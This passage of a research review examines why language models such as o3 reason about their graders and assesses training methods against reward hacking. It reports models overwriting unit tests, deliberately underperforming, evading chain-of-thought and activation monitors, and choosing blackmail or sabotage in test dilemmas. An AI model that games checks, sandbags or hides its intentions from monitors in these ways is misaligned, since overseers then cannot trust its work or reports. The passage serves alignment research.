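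Research on misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts also supports the proposal. One reader of the post reported that models answer honestly if someone interrupts them while they are cheating to ask whether they are doing what they should. Betley replied that this fits the proposal, because the question looks nothing like the environments where hacking was rewarded. These reports are anecdotal, and Betley describes the proposal as far from proven.

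The rival view is that a single persona works out what each grader wants. To show the difference, Betley imagines training a model to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". On the rival view, the model would come to believe in a grader who has this odd preference, but Betley doubts that the model would think of a grader at all.

Split personas don't readily explain why o3 wrote more about graders as training went on. Betley speculates, with about 30% confidence, that it did so because "the grader would want this" works as a general excuse. A well-behaved model would almost never write that it is about to do something bad, so training can more easily reinforce an excuse than an admission. Schoen agreed that this could be part of the explanation. But models also think about graders when they have nothing to excuse, and Anthropic's steering experiment suggests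 that these thoughts help them earn reward.

The proposal is also hard to falsify. If a model can have any persona in any context, almost any mixture of good and bad behaviour is consistent with the proposal. Schoen was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted about grader-pleasing before researchers observed it.

Betley suggested two tests in the comments. Researchers could take a model that often thinks about graders and train it to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, then see whether it starts to claim that the grader wants simple language. They could also train a model on a behaviour that it explains by appealing to a grader, then ask it what the grader wants. A correct answer would suggest that the model uses an internal concept of the grader's preferences.

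Another post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, suggests that the persona theory may apply only to weak reinforcement learning. Under strong training, the chain of thought can become less readable and less faithful, which wouldn't happen if training only selected one human-like character over another. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but a model could still behave differently in different contexts even if none of its personas resembled a person.

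### Do models have a concept of "the grader"?

Nostalgebraist also objects that terms such as "metagaming" partly describe what researchers intended, rather than what a model is doing. For example, Alice and Bob might send a model the same programming task, Alice with only the task in mind and Bob expecting the model to consider how he will mark it. If the model thinks about marking, it steps outside the scenario Alice intended but stays within the one Bob intended. The model can't find out which kind of prompt it has received without thinking about the author, which already counts as metagaming.

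In one of OpenAI's published transcripts, a benchmark question asked o3 whether some text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and the model tried to remember which dataset the question came from. To work out the intended answer, nostalgebraist had to look up the paper that introduced the dataset. Some of what researchers count as reasoning about oversight may therefore be an ordinary attempt to interpret an unclear request.

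Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition, and said the transcript was public partly to show how tangled the reasoning can become. In one of the clearer cases, a model taking a test of its abilities reasoned that it shouldn't cheat because a monitor might be watching, although the task mentioned no monitor.

A model may recognise a graded episode more easily than an evaluation that researchers have disguised as real use, because people who set tasks usually want to make clear what counts as success. A commenter on the study by Højmark and colleagues suggested that training could strengthen a general concept of grading that the model learned in pretraining, because unit tests and similar cues recur across training tasks on many topics.

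The study is good evidence that o3 had some such concept, at least in coding tasks. Even nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far this extends beyond tasks that look graded.

### Why nobody can name o3's motive

Schoen thinks researchers can't tell what the late o3 checkpoints were seeking. A common reaction was that they were "just" seeking reward on the episode, which would make them less worrying than schemers.

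To test what a model is pursuing, Redwood Research suggests that developers truthfully offer it full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it knows developers may then decide not to deploy it. A schemer or an influence-seeker should decline the offer so that it stays hidden. But the test works only if the model believes the offer, and the late o3 checkpoints responded to almost any mention of reward with layers of speculation about what someone wanted them to think.

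One commenter thought that the number game was close to a fair test, since a schemer would be unwise to expose itself just to follow a hint about reward. Schoen replied that the model often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted it to follow the hint. A schemer could also expect to avoid heavy retraining, since developers rarely respond that way to such a small offence.

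A model's chain of thought can also stop showing why it seeks reward. Schoen would bet that a model that first sought reward to serve some long-term goal could come to seek it as a rule of thumb, because doing so works so well in training. Its reasoning would then look like that of a model that values reward for its own sake. Schoen doubts that these checkpoints had a coherent long-term plan, but only because they weren't capable of long tasks, a reason that won't apply to more capable models.

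Some experiments could still rule out particular motives. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, which can show whether the model follows the grader over the user. If it does, that counts against one of the more benign possibilities Redwood Research describes, in which the model wants to help but has learned to assume that users want whatever scores well. Such a model should change course when it learns that the user wants something else. The test can't distinguish terminal from instrumental training-gamers, since both would follow the grader.

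Researchers could separate these motives by using invented documents to teach a model that its developers will discard it if it scores high on a certain test. A model that wants only current reward should still score well, while an influence-seeker or a schemer should hold back. OpenAI's sandbagging test put a similar conflict in the prompt, and the released version of o3 sometimes did badly on purpose. This suggests that o3 cared about something besides its score on the questions, unless it thought the real grader would reward it for holding back.

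Distinguishing an influence-seeker from a schemer would be harder still, because both would behave well as long as misbehaviour might get them replaced. They differ mainly in how far ahead they look. A test would need to offer the model an advantage that would benefit it only long after its deployment ends, and the model would have to believe that the offer was real and that nobody would notice if it accepted.

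## Can training be arranged so that the grader does not become the goal?

Developers can change a model's training without knowing exactly what the model is pursuing. They can fix the tasks it exploits, tell it that an exploit is permitted, penalise what it writes in its chain of thought, or train it towards better values. Any of these may improve its behaviour, but a model that aims to satisfy its grader would also behave better once it learned that the grader's standards had changed.

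For example, if developers start penalising code that accepts 30 February, a model that aims only for a high score will learn to reject the date, and so will one that aims for correct dates. To tell them apart, researchers would need a test like Højmark and colleagues', which changes what the model believes about its grader.

### Repairing the task

If the grader accepts only what the developers want, the model has no flaw to exploit. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, compares training with such a grader to methods that leave a flaw in place but are meant to stop the model from learning to use it.

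In the benchmark, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trains on medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode site. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. Before training, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the trick within about 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, it used the trick to pass without a correct solution on 79% of test problems, even though the function often had a different name in those problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. A copy trained with the loophole closed almost never hacked.

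Other copies trained with the loophole open and a monitor that flagged hacks. A flagged rollout either lost as much reward as a correct solution earns (the penalty) or was left out of the update (screening). With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening, and both copies became better at programming than the one trained with no loophole. The 0.9% probably comes from credit assignment. Screening removed rollouts that passed only by overwriting the tests, but kept those that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem. These earned full reward, so overwriting kept becoming more common.

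Real monitors make mistakes. A probe that read the model's activations was right about 80% of the time during training, yet a penalty based on it eliminated hacking. An otherwise perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped did worse: one run learned to hack, and the hacking rate averaged 15%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time as a judge. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but the model being trained learned much less programming.

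An imperfect penalty can also be too small. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, a monitor catches 90% of hacks, and the penalty subtracts 1 from the reward of each hack caught. Hacks then earn 0.1 on average. If honest attempts at a hard problem succeed only 5% of the time, they earn 0.05 on average, so the update still favours hacking. With a penalty of 2, hacks would earn −0.8 on average.

Some models may have learned to fool the monitor. In runs where hacking became common, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, the model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In another, with the probe as monitor, the model added more comments that misdescribed its code. There were too few such runs to be sure of the pattern.

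These rates measure how often a model hacks, not why it stopped. A model that had learned to expect a monitor would score as well as one that had lost any inclination to hack. *Steering RL Training* did not test for the difference. Its model answered without a chain of thought, so it may have learned only a habit.

Repairing the task removes most of the advantage of thinking about the grader, but it doesn't weaken a model's existing aim of pleasing the grader, because pleasing a sound grader also earns full reward.

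### Permission to exploit

Developers can't find every flaw in a grader in advance. Inoculation prompting leaves the exploit in place, but the training prompt asks for it or permits it, so a model that uses it isn't breaking instructions. Developers remove the request or permission after training.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with supervised training. They finetuned a small model on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later hacked less and solved more problems under ordinary prompts. Irrelevant instructions worked much worse, so it isn't enough for the training and test prompts to differ. In an experiment on flattery, changing the wording from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

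The effect may arise partly because the model has less to learn. If the instruction makes every rollout in a group exploit the tests, none scores above the average and the update changes nothing. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions that strongly elicited a behaviour before training usually did more to prevent it afterwards.

Permission may also change what the update reinforces, because an exploit that the user allows is no longer disobedience. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that permission limited the spread of misbehaviour, and they also tested training prompts that forbade exploits. Misalignment was far higher with those prompts than with ones that encouraged exploits, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Anthropic now uses inoculation in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect.

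Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the benefit of permitting hacking on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, then averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Runs that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. The replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom on other open models had found no measurable benefit.

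Telling a model during training that it may use an exploit is less effective at stopping it from using the exploit elsewhere. In *Steering RL Training*, some models trained with this permission rarely hacked under ordinary prompts, while others hacked almost every time. The instruction that best prevented hacking also reduced programming ability the most.

Inoculation can also leave a model with bad behaviour that certain prompts bring back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When a test prompt used the same answer format as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating the model, by training it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, reduced this to 1% or less in most runs. But the rate was nearly 100% when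 the test prompt included that instruction, and it was also substantial when the prompt included an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was used again, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found a possible reason why some prompts bring a behaviour back. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that did so most strongly produced hidden states similar to those in inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did.

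A model that pursues its grader can keep that aim through inoculated training. It can take the permission as a description of what this grader accepts, and behave better elsewhere because it expects a stricter grader. Inoculation removes the extra reward for putting the grader above the user, since the user's prompt now permits what the grader rewards, but it doesn't penalise a model for caring about the grader. The Hitler result looks more like a habit triggered by a cue, because a model trying to satisfy whoever wrote the prompt wouldn't do what the prompt forbids. None of these studies gave inoculated models opposite beliefs about their grader, so they can't rule out grader-seeking.

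*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that openly encourages the model to represent its grader. Each training episode carries a label describing how it will be evaluated. Developers could later give the model a label describing a more careful evaluation than they can run in practice, and hope that it behaves accordingly. Two small experiments give initial evidence that such labels can steer behaviour.

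### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

Flawed training may give a model some bad motive, and Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers choose which one. Before reinforcement learning, they would teach the model to want a high score on its current task and to believe what they tell it about scoring. When the model exploited a flaw during training, the update would then strengthen this motive instead of a worse one, such as a desire for long-term power. The motive is named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. In deployment, developers would promise the model the maximum score whatever it did, so its other motives should determine its behavior.

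Redwood Research acknowledges several risks. Making the score prominent could lead to more and earlier exploits. The model might connect its skills with the score and stop trying hard once the score was certain. Having one aim instead of scattered habits could also make the model better at scheming. If its exploits are habits, promising the score won't stop them. The most serious risk is that the desire for a high score displaces the model's better motives, because that desire alone is enough to earn full reward. Developers might then struggle to restore those motives, since a reward-seeker would give aligned answers in alignment training just to score well. Satisfying such a preference also wouldn't keep people safe from AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, as *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* points out.

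*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, using programming problems that each had one wrong test. The researchers trained the model on documents about an invented AI with this motive, then on 200 examples in which that AI hacks because its score is not yet assured. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked about 10% of the time when the prompt promised it a full score. Without the 200 examples, it hacked about 100% of the time despite the promise. The best general inoculation prompt left hacking at about 50%, and one that named the exact exploit reduced it to about 0%, though the inoculated models had no preparatory training.

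Of these training methods, this one comes closest to testing beliefs about the grader, because the researchers varied the information in the prompt about the model's score. A model that hacks to get a score should stop when the score is certain, and this one mostly did. But the 200 examples had paired hacking with a particular statement in the prompt, so the model may have learned that statement as a cue. When the prompt did not guarantee the score, the model also hacked simple problems with correct tests, which a model aiming only for the score had no need to do, since an honest solution would have earned full score.

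Documents may also be a weak way to change what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended this view even when challenged. Yet after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than every run without the documents. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how further training will affect it. The method did work when the documents linked hacking to something new, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more easily than they can override existing ones.

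### Penalties on the chain of thought

Models often write in their chain of thought that they are about to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising such statements can remove them without stopping the cheating. *Steering RL Training* cites their work as evidence that models can learn to evade monitors that penalise such statements.

The training rule helps explain this outcome. Suppose that, of eight rollouts on a task, four cheat and announce it, one cheats silently, and three try honestly and fail. Cheating adds 1 to the reward and announcing it subtracts 1. The silent cheat therefore scores 1 and the other seven rollouts score 0, which gives the silent cheat an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The update makes silent cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely. A penalty on the cheating itself would avoid this, but only if the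 monitor could detect cheating without the announcement.

A model that aims to satisfy its grader could pass this training by learning that the grader reads its reasoning. So if the model stops writing about the grader afterwards, that doesn't show that it has lost the aim. o3 almost stopped writing about graders in one test after its safety training, and that result is ambiguous for the same reason.

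The chain of thought can also become less informative because models need it less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings make it more important to monitor activations too, though neither shows that the models are hiding anything. Penalising what a probe finds in the activations could create the same incentive to evade the probe, although the probe penalty in *Steering RL Training* continued to work well over 200 steps.

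### Training towards better values

Rewarding honesty in training might improve a model's behaviour more widely, just as rewarding cheating can worsen it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* by replacing 5% of a standard OpenAI reinforcement learning mix with invented conversations. These covered fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk, and each conversation had its own grading criteria. The resulting model did better than one trained on the standard mix with the same compute in 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points.

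In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the model only on conversations about health. It still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. With training on all the traits, refusals across the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, but this doesn't fully explain the gains. When the researchers compared only answers where neither model refused, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

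In a control run, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement. So the gains depended on what the grader rewarded, not just on the conversation topics. This doesn't show that the model adopted the traits, because a model trying to satisfy its grader could show the same gains. It could have learned that graders reward honesty, and acted honestly whenever it suspected it was being graded.

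Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The model improved on 14 of them, though by only 3.6 points on average, and the researchers accept that its awareness of being evaluated may still contribute. The impossible programming tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that expected the tests to decide its score should have kept cheating. But the model may have expected a judge to read its code, and the researchers didn't vary that expectation.

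Anthropic has relied more on explaining good behaviour than on rewarding it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mostly with supervised training. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and compared several kinds of training data:

| Additional training data | Misaligned actions |
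|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data was the most efficient, at 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the largest set of similar dilemmas. The quality of the answers also mattered. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

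Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved results on the test but not on a broader audit, as one would expect from a model that had learned what such tests measure. Training on examples of advice to users improved both. This is better evidence of changed values, because advising a user in a chat has little in common with acting alone with tools. Supervised training also gives a model no score to pursue, since the update makes the example text more likely. But a model could still learn from the examples what Anthropic approves of, and one whose goal was approval would behave the same way, a possibility Kutasov and colleagues didn't test.

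Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it didn't reward the model for abandoning its values. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Jose and Stastny cite less encouraging results from OpenAI, where Korbak and colleagues found that the gains from similar training disappeared in more realistic settings or after reasoning training.

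In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* similarly found that the obvious training data generalised poorly and that only some carefully made data did better. A model would show this narrow pattern if it had learned where its graders reward good character, but also if it had separate habits for separate contexts.
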